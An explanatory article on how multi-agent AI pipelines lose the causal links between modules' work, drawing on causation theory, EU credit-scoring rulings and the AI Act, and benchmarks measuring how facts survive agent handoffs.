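# Cross-agent inference gaps: how explanations lose the causal links between AI modules

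## Why an explanation can omit the step that joins two modules' work

Many AI systems divide a job among several parts. For example, one part looks up facts, another interprets them, and a third writes the answer. Some answers depend on a cross-agent inference, which is a conclusion drawn from facts that one part gathered and another interpreted or combined. An explanation of the answer has an inference gap if it leaves out a link on which that conclusion depended. A reader can then have a correct account of every part and still not learn why the answer follows.

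### Modules, agents and the records of a run

A module is a part of an AI system with its own inputs and outputs, such as a search tool, a classifier that sorts documents, or a language model with one assigned job. An agent is a module built on a language model that can take several steps, use tools and send messages. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) say that agents differ from simpler uses of a language model because they repeat a cycle of planning, acting with the tools they have, and observing the outcome. They define a system as multi-agent when more than one agent operates in it and the agents can affect what each other does or knows.

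A handoff is the passing of information from one module to another, though software developers often use the word more narrowly. In OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, a guide for programmers, a handoff moves control of the conversation to a specialist agent, which then writes the next reply. The guide contrasts this with a manager agent that calls specialists as tools and writes the reply itself. Both designs pass information between modules, so both contain handoffs in the wider sense. The manager design is more exposed to inference gaps because the agent that writes the answer did not do the underlying work.

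A trace records which modules acted during a run, in what order, and what each received and produced. OpenAI's *Tracing* documentation gives the example of a 97-second session in which a main agent delegated work to two subagents. The trace has 3 entries for agents, 11 for model responses and 10 for tool calls. The entries are arranged in a tree, each under the agent that performed the step, and a timeline shows that the two subagents worked at the same time. An engineer can open any entry and read its recorded inputs and outputs, but the tree does not mark one statement as the reason for another.

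Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and what happened to it. *PROV-DM*, a data model from the web standards body W3C, defines it as information about what went into making something, including the materials, the steps and the people responsible. Readers can use this information to judge how far to trust the result.

### How a typical pipeline runs

In a common arrangement, a planner splits the question into tasks, retrievers gather material, an analyst draws conclusions from it, and a writer turns them into text. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a research feature that works much like this, with some of the roles merged. A lead agent plans the work and starts several subagents, which search in parallel. Each subagent has its own context window, the stretch of text a model can take in at once, and returns only condensed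 findings. The lead agent combines these findings and decides whether to request more research. When it has enough, a separate citation agent uses the documents and the finished report to identify where citations belong.

Links can drop out at two points in such a design. First, a subagent that reads many pages and returns a few lines may leave out a detail that a later conclusion depends on. Second, the lead agent may base one sentence on findings from two subagents. The citation agent can attach both sources to that sentence, but the reader cannot tell from the citations how the sources combine.

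The risk varies among systems with several agents. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately built systems of connected agents, apart from coding tools that start worker agents for sub-tasks. Some customer-facing systems sent a query through several stages, but these typically passed the whole original context to the next agent, so Reid and colleagues saw little room for miscommunication. The risk is greater where modules condense what they pass on, as they must when the material is too long for one model to read.

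### The rejected batch

Suppose a company uses four modules to decide whether to accept a batch of goods from a supplier. A records agent finds that the supplier's certificate expired on 3 March (fact A), and a logistics agent finds that the batch was made on 9 March (fact B). From these facts, an analyst concludes that the supplier made the batch without a valid certificate (C). A writer then outputs "Reject: compliance risk" and explains only that the analyst flagged a risk, omitting the step from A and B to C.

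| Module | What it receives | What it produces | Explanation of that module alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records agent | The certificate file | A: expired on 3 March | The expiry field reads 3 March |
| Logistics agent | The production log | B: made on 9 March | The log entry carries the date 9 March |
| Analyst | A and B | C: made without a valid certificate | Both dates weighed heavily in the output |
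| Writer | C | "Reject: compliance risk" | The analyst flagged a risk |

Every entry in the last column is true, but none states that A and B together imply C. An explanation of a single module relates its output to its inputs. The records agent never received the production date, so no explanation of that agent, however detailed, can mention B. Likewise, the logistics agent never received the expiry date. The writer received only C, so its explanation goes back no further than C.

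Only the analyst module had both facts. SHAP, a popular method for explaining a module's output, gives each input a score for its contribution. It adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the output. Suppose the output is 1 when the analyst flags the batch and 0 when it does not. The analyst needs both facts to flag the batch, so the first fact to arrive adds 0 and the second adds 1. Averaged over both orders, each fact scores ½. If a second analyst flags the batch on either fact alone, the first to arrive adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each again scores ½. A third analyst might add half a point of risk for each fact, which also gives each a score of ½. The three analysts use different logic but receive identical explanations. Scores for pairs of inputs would separate the three cases, but even those would not show that one date falls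 after the other, which is the relation that matters.

The analyst might also have written that the certificate lapsed six days before production. That sentence would close most of the gap if it reached the reader, but in the example the writer dropped it. Even when such a sentence survives, it is the agent's own report of its reasoning. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, ranks links that rest on an agent's self-report as the weakest kind. A model may cite a passage it did not use. The analyst's sentence also assumes both dates are correct, and only the accounts of the two earlier agents can show whether "3 March" came from the certificate or from a guess.

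The omission makes a wrong conclusion harder to catch. A and B imply C only if the certificate is the one that covers this batch and the supplier has not renewed it in the meantime, and both premises are unstated. If the supplier renewed it on 5 March, A and B are both true but C is false. A quality manager who reads that the certificate expired on 3 March and the batch dates from 9 March will probably think to ask about a renewal, but one who reads only that the analyst flagged a risk has no dates to prompt that question.

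Errors also occur in real runs when one module passes its result to another. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that had to find the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. Code returned the correct pair, Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread it as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake went into the final answer. An explanation of the code would have shown correct work, and a provenance record would have traced the answer to a sound source. Guo and colleagues conclude that knowing where information came from is different from knowing how a later step used it.

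Wang and colleagues draw a related distinction between influence and support. A causal link exists when changing the earlier item would have changed the later one. A support link records that one claim (a single statement that can be true or false) is evidence or a premise for another. One link can exist without the other. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. In the certificate case, the reader needs the support link to see why rejecting the batch would be reasonable, and the causal link to see that the system rejected it for that reason.

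### The explanation paradox

Slany, Amling and colleagues encountered this problem while designing a system for financial auditors, which they describe in *Towards Explainable Multi-Agent Systems with GraphRAG*, a paper for an October 2025 workshop. Their test version used public stock data. One module predicted a company's yearly return, another predicted the average return of its sector, and each listed how much weight it gave each economic indicator. In one example, the company module gave the most weight to gross domestic product (0.22) and unemployment (0.21), while the sector module gave unemployment a weight of 0.55. The system stored all this in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. A language model then retrieved both sets of results and wrote a comparison using only what the graph contained.

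Someone who reads the comparison cannot tell how far it rests on the company module and how far on the sector module, even though each prediction comes with its reasons and the language model has no other material. Slany and colleagues call this the "explanation paradox", in which every component is explainable but its contribution to the answer stays opaque. They worry that an auditor could plan the whole examination around overstated or understated risks.

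This is a paradox only in a loose sense, because the stored explanations cover why each module made its prediction, while the auditor is asking what the language model did with the predictions. To answer that, the paper proposes scoring each agent's importance by leaving out one agent's material at a time. The score indicates which modules contributed, but that is not enough in the certificate case. The quality manager could learn that the records and logistics agents both mattered and still not know that the order of the two dates decided the outcome.

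Other work has stopped at the same point. *Towards LLM-generated explanations for Component-based Knowledge Graph Question Answering Systems* (2025) generates a readable explanation for each component of a question-answering system, but leaves explaining how the components aggregate to further research. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025), a review of risk management for agentic AI systems, states that explaining a joint result requires tracing what each agent did and how their collaboration produced the result. One remedy it suggests is to apply SHAP to each agent, treating messages from other agents as inputs. For the certificate analyst, this gives the two scores of ½.

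### Why component explanations do not add up

In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) give the fullest general argument that explaining each part of a system is not enough to explain the whole. Their position paper, from the Vector Institute in Canada, contains no experiments. They imagine an investigator who has a good explanation of every component and wants to know why the system failed. They see three obstacles to combining these explanations.

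One obstacle is that the modules' explanations are of incompatible kinds. A module that reads images comes with a heat map of the pixels that mattered, a language model with weights on words, and a tool with a log of its actions. The investigator has no common scale for judging whether a badly read pixel did more harm than a badly chosen tool. The obstacle is smaller when all the modules exchange text, as in the certificate example, but even there the investigator can't add a date field in a file to a score of ½.

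The delay between an error and the failure it causes is another obstacle. In their illustration, a perception error at one step narrows the reasoning two steps later, affects the choice of tool two steps after that, and causes a visible failure only seven steps after the original error. An explanation of the failing step can be accurate and still point to the wrong place. If the records agent had misread the expiry date, the writer's and analyst's accounts would be just as tidy.

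Their remaining obstacle arises when a system serves many users at once. Overlapping runs can produce thousands of component explanations, and the investigator must work out which request failed and whether a bad decision or a shortage of computing resources caused the failure. Part of this problem is record-keeping, and traces like those in the OpenAI documentation already link each step to one session and one agent. However, Zhu and colleagues observe that few deployed systems keep detailed logs of what passes between agents.

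They also object to scoring whole modules with SHAP. The method needs the result for every subset of modules, but a pipeline with a module missing often produces nothing. The certificate pipeline has four modules, which make 16 subsets, and only the complete set produces a justified verdict. If every incomplete subset counts as a failure, each module scores ¼, whatever it did.

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a study from the same institute, provides some experimental support. It compared scoring methods such as SHAP with checks on the trace. For single predictions, the scores ranked the inputs consistently (a rank correlation of 0.86). On two sets of agent tasks, one of them airline customer service, the scores showed which general behaviours were associated with success but did not reliably locate what had gone wrong in a particular run. The trace checks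 did, using a language model that read each trace without being shown the outcome and marked which rules of good conduct the agent had broken. Failures to keep track of the current state of the task were 2.7 times as common in failed runs. The study supports the point about delay better than the other two points, because it examined agents working through long tasks, not conclusions that combine several agents' findings.

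Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, studied systems whose components each estimate part of a larger problem. Similarly, the combined estimates in these systems can break the rules of probability even when every component obeys them. Across 1,876 groups of related estimates from four language models, the share that broke the rules ranged from 33% to 94%. These are failures of consistency rather than explanation, but both kinds of failure arise because checks on individual components don't cover the relations between them.

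### Names for the problem

The problem has no settled name. "Cross-agent inference gap" is a descriptive label, and researchers use other terms for related problems. The closest is probably "oversight illegibility", which Reid and colleagues use when each agent's log is readable but no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning. Wang and colleagues use a broader term, "process-level accountability gap", for anything about a run that the final answer does not reveal. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the missing information is the agent's intent. Two agents may leave identical records of the same database check, even though one ran it as part of a routine sweep and the other because of a clue in an error message.

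Two other terms sound similar to "cross-agent inference gap" but describe different problems. The "gap in accountability" in *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) concerns which agent wrote which part of a text. The "attribution gap" in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) concerns actions that nobody can trace back to a task a human authorised. Even if a company closed both gaps and knew who wrote "Reject: compliance risk" and who had permitted the check, its quality manager would still not know about the two dates.

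## Deciding which links an explanation must show

To close the gap in the certificate case, the company has to choose which links to show the quality manager. It cannot decide from a diagram of the run alone, because an arrow between two boxes can stand for any of four relations, and not all of them help explain the verdict.

### Four relations behind one arrow

Order in time means only that one step came before another. Data flow means that one module's output reached another module. Wang and colleagues distinguish the other two relations, evidential support and causal dependence, as support links and causal links. All four are easy to confuse in the original example because they all hold between the expiry date and the analyst's conclusion. With small additions to the example, some hold without the others.

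| Addition to the example | Order in time | Data flow | Support | Causal dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The records agent finishes before the logistics agent starts | Yes | No | No | No |
| The logistics agent also sends the analyst the batch's weight, which the analyst ignores | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A letter confirming that the certificate lapsed sits in a folder that no module opens | No | No | Yes | No |
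| A slow pricing agent uses up the time allowed, so the system skips its check for renewals | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The message about the weight is probably the easiest to misread. The trace shows that the logistics agent sent it and the analyst received it, so a diagram based on the trace will contain an arrow between the two agents, even though the analyst would have flagged the batch at any weight.

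Someone who looks only for good evidence might cite the letter, which played no part in the run even though it is a sound reason to believe that the certificate lapsed. Conversely, suppose the supplier renewed the certificate on 5 March and the skipped check would have found the renewal. The pricing agent's delay then caused the rejection, even though the agent sent the analyst nothing and its slowness is no evidence about any certificate. As the table shows, order in time and support can each occur without any of the other links. Data flow and causal dependence always involve order in time, because a module has to send a message before another can receive it, and a cause has to come before its effect.

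### When removing a message changes nothing

The simplest test for a causal link is counterfactual dependence. An outcome depends counterfactually on an earlier event if both happened and the outcome would not have happened without the event. The test needs a specific alternative to the event. For example, the analyst would still have flagged a batch made on 9 March if the certificate had expired on 5 March instead of 3 March, but not if it had expired on 3 April.

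The test fails when a system has a backup. Suppose an archive agent also reads the certificate and sends the analyst the same expiry date. The analyst flags the batch if it has the production date and at least one copy of the expiry date. If either the records agent's message or the archive agent's is missing, the analyst still has the other copy and reaches the same verdict. By the simple test, neither message caused the verdict, yet if both were missing, the analyst would have no expiry date.

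Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl designed their account of actual causation, meaning the causation of one particular event, to handle cases like this. The 2005 version, in *Causes and Explanations*, works roughly as follows:

1. Write a model with a variable for each relevant event and an equation for how each depends on the others. Here, the analyst flags the batch if the production date arrived and at least one copy of the expiry date did.
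2. Check that the candidate cause and the outcome both happened.
3. Look for a setting of the other variables in which the outcome depends counterfactually on the candidate. If the archive agent's copy had never arrived, removing the records agent's message would reverse the verdict.
4. Check that the imagined setting does not prevent the outcome by itself. With the archive copy missing and the records agent's message in place, the analyst must still flag the batch, and it does. This must also remain true if parts of the imagined setting, or steps between cause and outcome, return to their actual values.
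5. Remove anything superfluous from the candidate. "The records agent's message and the weight" fails, because the message is enough.

Both copies of the date pass the test, so each message is a cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) later tightened the third step by allowing other variables to be held only at their actual values. The archive copy did arrive, so the test can no longer be run as if it hadn't. Neither message is then a cause by itself, but the two together are. Under either version, an explanation should mention the expiry date. A method that leaves out one agent at a time, like the one Slany and colleagues proposed for auditors, would give both messages a score of zero.

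The answer also depends on how much detail the model contains. Suppose the analyst reads only the first copy to arrive, which came from the records agent. Most people would say that this message caused the verdict and that the archive copy was a spare. A model that covers only which messages arrived treats the two alike. Adding a variable for which copy the analyst read separates them. If the test holds fixed that the analyst did not read the archive copy, removing the records agent's message changes the verdict, and no similar step makes the archive copy a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that judgments of actual causation are subjective in that they depend on the model. In practice, someone explaining a run cannot tell the cause from the spare if the trace records what each module received but not what it used.

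Researchers have not agreed on a definition of actual causation. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) calls the Halpern–Pearl definitions by far the most influential but counts dozens of papers that try to improve on them. It compares twelve formal definitions, one of which is equivalent to Halpern's latest. Richard Wright's NESS test, a related idea from legal theory, is easier to use by hand. It counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The records agent's message and the production date were enough for the analyst together, but neither was enough alone, so both are causes. The test suits explanation because it leads the writer to a complete set of reasons, while a ranking of influences might omit one.

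### How much each link mattered

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern replace the yes-or-no question with a number. An item's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that item. The production date came from only one agent, so *k* is 0 and its score is 1. The outcome would depend on either copy of the expiry date only if the other were removed, so for each copy *k* is 1 and the score is ½. In their election example, every winning vote in a 6–5 victory is decisive and scores 1, but in an 11–0 victory five other voters would have to switch sides before a given vote became decisive, so each vote scores 1/6.

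Unlike SHAP scores, these numbers are not shares of the credit, and in the example they add up to 2. A reader who sees ½ next to the expiry date might think it mattered less than the production date, but the conclusion needs both equally. Each message containing the expiry date scores low because another message could have replaced it. A developer who wants to know which module the system could do without should score messages, but someone choosing what to tell the quality manager should score facts and count duplicates once.

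There is some evidence that Chockler and Halpern's measure matches how people assign responsibility within a group. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, describes work by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which participants judged players in a triangle-counting game. The measure predicted these judgments better than a simple counterfactual test or a measure of how far off each player's count was. However, judging players in a game is quite different from reading an explanation of an AI system.

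All of these tests also pick up background conditions. The rejection depended on the company's rule that every batch needs a valid certificate, and on the servers running that day. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition that takes account of what is normal, which is known to affect what people call a cause. A lapsed certificate is unusual, so the explanation mentions it and leaves out the running servers. This filter can remove too much. If the system skips the renewal check in every run, the omission is normal and the filter would drop it, even though a developer or an auditor would want to know about it.

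### Different readers need different links

A developer repairing the system needs causal links, whether or not they provide evidence. In the run with the slow pricing agent, the developer needs to know that the delay made the system miss its renewal check. More evidence that the certificate had expired would not help, and the developer can probably find the two dates in the trace anyway.

An auditor needs to know whether the conclusion was justified and whether the company can prove it. For that, the auditor needs the source of each date, the rule that made a lapsed certificate a reason to reject, and the unstated premise that nobody had renewed it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that an explanation of an agent's action cover why the agent acted, on which instruction, from which retrieved source and with which permission. An auditor would want all of these,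 plus the step that combined the sources if there were several.

Auditors may also have to judge people, and Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame is meant for that. It is the responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they believed. Suppose an engineer switches off the renewal check because she is 90% sure that the analyst also looks for renewals. If she is right, her change causes no wrong rejection and her responsibility is 0. If she is wrong, her responsibility is 1. Her degree of blame is therefore 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The auditor would then ask whether she had good grounds for being 90% sure.

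The person affected by a decision usually wants to know whether it was right and how to contest it. The facts about the person and how those facts combined matter more for this than which module ran when. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, argues that methods for generating explanations are inadequate here and that the law should ask for "justifiable AI". In the terms used above, the person needs support links. They also need causal links, because a justification may have played no part in the decision, like the letter in the unopened folder.

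### Two credit scores before the EU Court of Justice

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has decided two cases in which one company computed a credit score and another acted on it. The handoff between the companies raised the same question of who can explain what as a handoff between AI modules does.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to meet their payment commitments, but it does not grant or refuse loans. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, and it gives that person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which arose after a lender refused someone credit, the CJEU considered whether SCHUFA's score was such a decision or only preparation for the lender's. The Court held that producing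 the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. One of its reasons was that a lender generally does not have the information needed to explain the score. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the ruling places the duties on the credit agency and not just on the lender.

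The ruling makes a legal duty depend on a causal link. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* notes that the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in the refusal. If the lender had received the score and ignored it, the score would be like the message about the batch's weight, and SCHUFA would not have made the decision.

The SCHUFA judgment left open how much the agency must explain, a question that came up in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and cited trade secrecy to withhold more. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information CK received even suggested that her credit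 standing was very good. An expert appointed by that court thought she should get her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals behind those values. The expert also thought she should get a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the explanation.

The CJEU held that CK had a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard, but the company must still give an explanation even if its system is complex. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. It also held that Dun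 & Bradstreet must explain any difference between the score it reported to her and the one it actually used. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

Both judgments concern the company that made the score. But whether CK was refused presumably also depended on the score the operator required. If Dun & Bradstreet told her that a different address would have raised her score by ten points, she would still need the operator's threshold to know whether ten points would have got her the contract. She could therefore be left with an inference gap even if each company explained its own part correctly.

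### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a duty for the deployer, the organisation that acts on the output. The current text, published as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, lets affected people ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers most systems on the Act's Annex III list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right, so it adds least where the GDPR already entitles people to a full explanation.

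Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it has little to apply to until 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to that later date, including the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the regulation did not postpone, but it depends on that classification. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore treats December 2027 as the date that matters in practice. Even then, the amended Act covers high-risk systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly, with a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for those intended for public authorities. On a literal reading, a bank could keep using an older scoring system without owing anyone an Article 86 explanation.

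The article also leaves the content of the explanation fairly open. According to a manual written for Austria's Ministry of Social Affairs, the article gives companies no detailed instructions on how to comply. A deployer may also depend on what the system's developer discloses. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) suggests that developers supply a card describing each explanation and its limitations. The deployer could then use the card to write its own explanation for the person affected. In CK's case, a card would help the operator explain the score, but only the operator could add its own threshold.

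Neither law would help the supplier of the rejected batch if the supplier is a company. The GDPR protects individuals' personal data, and checking certificates for goods is not on the Annex III list. The quality manager could ask for a better explanation but would have no legal right to one.

### A rule for choosing links

The following rule draws on the NESS test and the two judgments. The explainer should start from the conclusion and find a set of facts and assumptions that the system actually used and that was enough for the conclusion, but would not have been enough with any member removed. The explanation should show every member of the set that the reader would not take for granted, and state how the members combine. It should include a further link only if that link would help this reader repair the system, check the conclusion or contest it.

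The quality manager needs to know only that the certificate expired on 3 March, that the supplier made the batch six days later, and that the system assumed nobody had renewed the certificate in between. The developer also needs to know about the pricing agent's delay. The auditor needs the sources of both dates and the rule behind the rejection, and the supplier needs to know that proof of a renewal before 9 March would reverse the verdict. The order in which the agents ran, the weight of the batch and the second copy of the expiry date can stay in the trace.

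A language model can produce different outputs from the same inputs, so "enough" is a matter of degree. The writer may only be able to show that the two dates usually lead the analyst to flag a batch.

A complete account of causes quickly becomes unreadable, though some readers will object that an honest explanation would show every one. The 97-second session in OpenAI's documentation has 24 entries, which form 276 pairs. Testing a single pair with the Halpern–Pearl method could mean considering every combination of the other 22 entries being present or absent, about 4.2 million combinations. The CJEU took a similar view about readers when it ruled out a description of every step.

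The objection is stronger as a warning about who selects the links. "Equal weighting" was short and easy to read, but it didn't let CK see how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at her score. The Court's solution for trade secrets could also help keep explanations short. The affected person would get the few links that matter, and an authority could inspect the rest. The Digital Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office such powers over the systems it supervises. The Office can order companies to provide access and explanations, require them to keep data and documents, and appoint independent auditors. But an order to keep records is of little use if the system never recorded how the analyst used the two dates.

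## Measuring which facts survive between modules

For the quality manager to read that the certificate expired on 3 March, the records agent must pass that date to the analyst, and the analyst must pass it to the writer. A planted-fact test measures how often facts survive these handoffs. The tester gives the first modules facts whose correct values the tester knows, runs the system, and counts how many reach each later module.

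Invented facts work best, because a model can fill in a missing real fact from general knowledge. If one agent leaves out the capital of France, the next can put it back, but no model can guess that a certificate has the number QX-4471. The tester also has to decide what counts as survival. A search for the exact words takes little compute and is repeatable, but it misses paraphrases such as "the third of March" for "3 March". A language model acting as judge will recognise the paraphrase but can make mistakes.

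### Why a lost fact stays lost

The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, limits what later modules can know. Call the original evidence *E*, the first message *M*₁, and a second message, written from the first alone, *M*₂. Then

*I*(*E*; *M*₂) ≤ *I*(*E*; *M*₁),

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In plain words, a module that sees only a message cannot recover what the message left out.

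Suppose the records agent writes "expired in March" instead of "expired on 3 March". The analyst knows that the supplier made the batch on 9 March, but only 8 of the 31 possible expiry dates come before that day, so it can't tell which event came first. It might guess correctly, but it can't work out the date from the message.

The inequality sets an upper limit but does not predict a loss, since a module that copies its input loses nothing. It applies only if the first message is the module's only access to the evidence. If the analyst can open the certificate file, or an archive agent sends a second copy of the date, the analyst can recover what the records agent left out.

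A message can also contain enough information to make the decision but too little to explain it. In the certificate case, the analyst's conclusion reached the writer without either date. A test that scores only the verdict would not detect the missing dates.

*The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026) applies the inequality to debates in which copies of a language model read and revise each other's answers. The first theorem assumes that each round depends only on the round before, so on average the answers cannot gain information about the evidence from one round to the next. A second theorem covers debates that reintroduce the evidence, which can recover information lost in earlier rounds.

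The first theorem applies the data-processing inequality to a debate, so it holds only when the inequality's assumption does. A debate in which every agent can still see the source documents does not meet that assumption. Shin also concludes that the reasoning cannot be expected to become more faithful to the evidence, which is a stronger claim, because faithfulness and mutual information are different quantities. For example, an agent that deletes an invented claim from its answer learns nothing new about the evidence, but the evidence then supports a larger share of the answer.

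Shin had models judge scientific and general claims against evidence, with and without debate, and scored how well the evidence supported each statement in their reasoning. One debate design kept 88% of the accuracy of a model working without debate, but its support score fell by 43%. When a majority vote settled the debate, the score fell to 1.7% of its original level, probably partly because a vote conveys a verdict without the reasons for it. A procedure that repeatedly sent agents back to the evidence restored 98% of the score.

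### Twelve facts through six handoffs

The simplest planted-fact test is a relay, in which each agent passes on what it received. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, generated short work briefs that each contained twelve invented facts, such as who owned a task, which port number to use and what nobody was allowed to do. Six agents in turn rewrote the whole brief, each seeing only the previous agent's version. They used one of five formats:

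- free prose
- prose with an instruction to convey every fact and keep names, numbers and codes verbatim
- JSON, a standard data format, with six fixed fields
- lines of subject, relation and object
- lines pairing a label with a value

After each handoff, a capable model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, read only the latest message and answered twelve questions about it. A program then compared the answers with the original facts.

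When DeepSeek-v4-flash also did the rewriting, in separate calls, at least 97.3% of the facts remained after six handoffs in every format. Most of the small loss came when the first agent converted the brief into the format. The verbatim instruction gave perfect recall and used 26% fewer tokens than JSON. In another run, each agent first had to work out which item was most urgent. Its messages grew by 24% to 53%, but recall changed by less than two percentage points.

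Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model from 2024, kept between 61% and 82% of the facts, depending on the format. It converted prose into JSON poorly, and only 80% of the facts survived the first handoff, compared with 96% under the verbatim instruction. But JSON lost only 4.7 points over the next five handoffs, while free prose lost 21.8. Zeng suggests that fixed fields give each fact a stable place, although JSON may also do well because models were trained on so much of it.

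The small model's messages also show why a search for exact words can mislead. In three of the formats, more facts passed the word search than passed the questions. Zeng takes this as a sign that the messages kept the words but got the relations between them wrong, as when a message contains the right name but gives that person the wrong job. That error damages an explanation as much as losing the name would.

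Zeng then tested whether the relay would correct an error. After the third handoff, a program replaced the task owner's name with a false one, and the small model continued the relay from both the original and the altered version. The false name survived through the sixth handoff in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the format. The true name survived in 86% to 100%, so the relay preserved the false name about as well as the true one. The replacement did no detectable damage to the other eleven facts.

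No agent could have corrected the name, because nothing else in the brief indicated who the owner was. The certificate pipeline has the same weakness. If the records agent misreads 3 April as 3 March, the analyst has no other evidence of the expiry date and will reject the batch. The experiment does not show how a relay would treat an error that contradicts something else in the message, and it used only the small model.

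### How a merging agent drops a branch

*AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 tasks for teams of two to six agents in software engineering, IT operations and data engineering. In 232 of them, the first agent receives a tracer, a unique label such as DATASOURCE_CRM_API_V5 that the other agents should pass on unchanged. The tracer's score is the number of the deepest network layer it reaches divided by the number of the last layer, so a tracer that reaches layer 3 of 4 scores 75%. This score measures how far one item travelled, not what share of the facts survived.

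Average scores ranged from 62.6% to 94.0% across models. The shape of the network explained between 7% and 40% of the variance, depending on the model. When every agent could message every other, the tracer always reached the end. Results were worst in converging networks, in which several branches report to one agent.

| Model | Score, all networks | Score, chain | Score, converging | Tracer lost per handoff, chain | Tracer lost per handoff, converging |
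|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6% | 48.3% | 20.7% | 40% | 65% |
| GPT 4.1 mini | 80.3% | 75.9% | 49.4% | 16% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 84.5% | 83.9% | 64.4% | 8% | 27% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 94.0% | 97.4% | 81.7% | 3% | 16% |

The four models failed 90 times in all to get the tracer to the end of a converging network. In 47 of these failures, the tracer reached the agent that merged the branches and was missing from what that agent wrote. The loss happens in four steps:

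1. Several agents report to one, and only one report contains the constraint.
2. The merging agent has to turn the reports into a single plan. It writes about what most of them have in common and leaves the constraint out.
3. The plan is complete and well formed, so a check of the output finds no fault.
4. Later agents receive only the plan and cannot restore what is missing.

In one case, an agent merged reports from three others. One report included requirements that the company keep raw data for 97 days and disguise personal details. The merged plan covered data flows, hosting and processor load but omitted both requirements. In another case, one of two reports labelled a rule about approved software sources as a critical security constraint, but the merging agent wrote a full deployment file without the rule.

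Mazumder and colleagues attribute such losses to an agent weighing competing inputs and discarding what only a minority of branches support. Their records show where the tracer disappeared but not why. In the two cases above, they describe the other reports as omitting the constraint, not contradicting it. The amount of material to condense may therefore matter as much as conflict between inputs. Each task was written for one network shape, so some of the difference between shapes may come from the tasks, although they were balanced for subject and difficulty.

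In 42 of the 90 failures, an agent other than the merging agent lost the tracer. In 21 of these, the first agent had the tracer in its instructions but never included it in a message. In the other 21, the merging agent passed the tracer on and a later agent dropped it.

The analyst in the certificate example is a merging agent that receives the expiry date from only one branch. If several other agents also sent it reports about price, stock and delivery, the date is the kind of detail it would tend to omit.

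Correct minority answers disappear from debates in a similar way. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors in 3,211 failed debates into six broad categories. Of these debates, 94.9% had failures to recover from a mistake and 83.4% had failures in reaching consensus. The first figure is high partly by definition, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer has not recovered.

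The comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, at 35%. But agents settled on an answer too early in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones, and a wrong framing of the problem persisted in 60% and 8%, respectively. Consensus errors became more common in the second round, when agents first read each other's answers.

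Pitre and colleagues found that increasing a team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and the larger teams suppressed correct minority answers more often. Letting agents look up documents helped far more, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several documents. This fits the point about routes to the evidence, because an agent that can look something up does not depend on what the others pass on. The categories describe what went wrong in a debate, but they do not identify the step that caused it.

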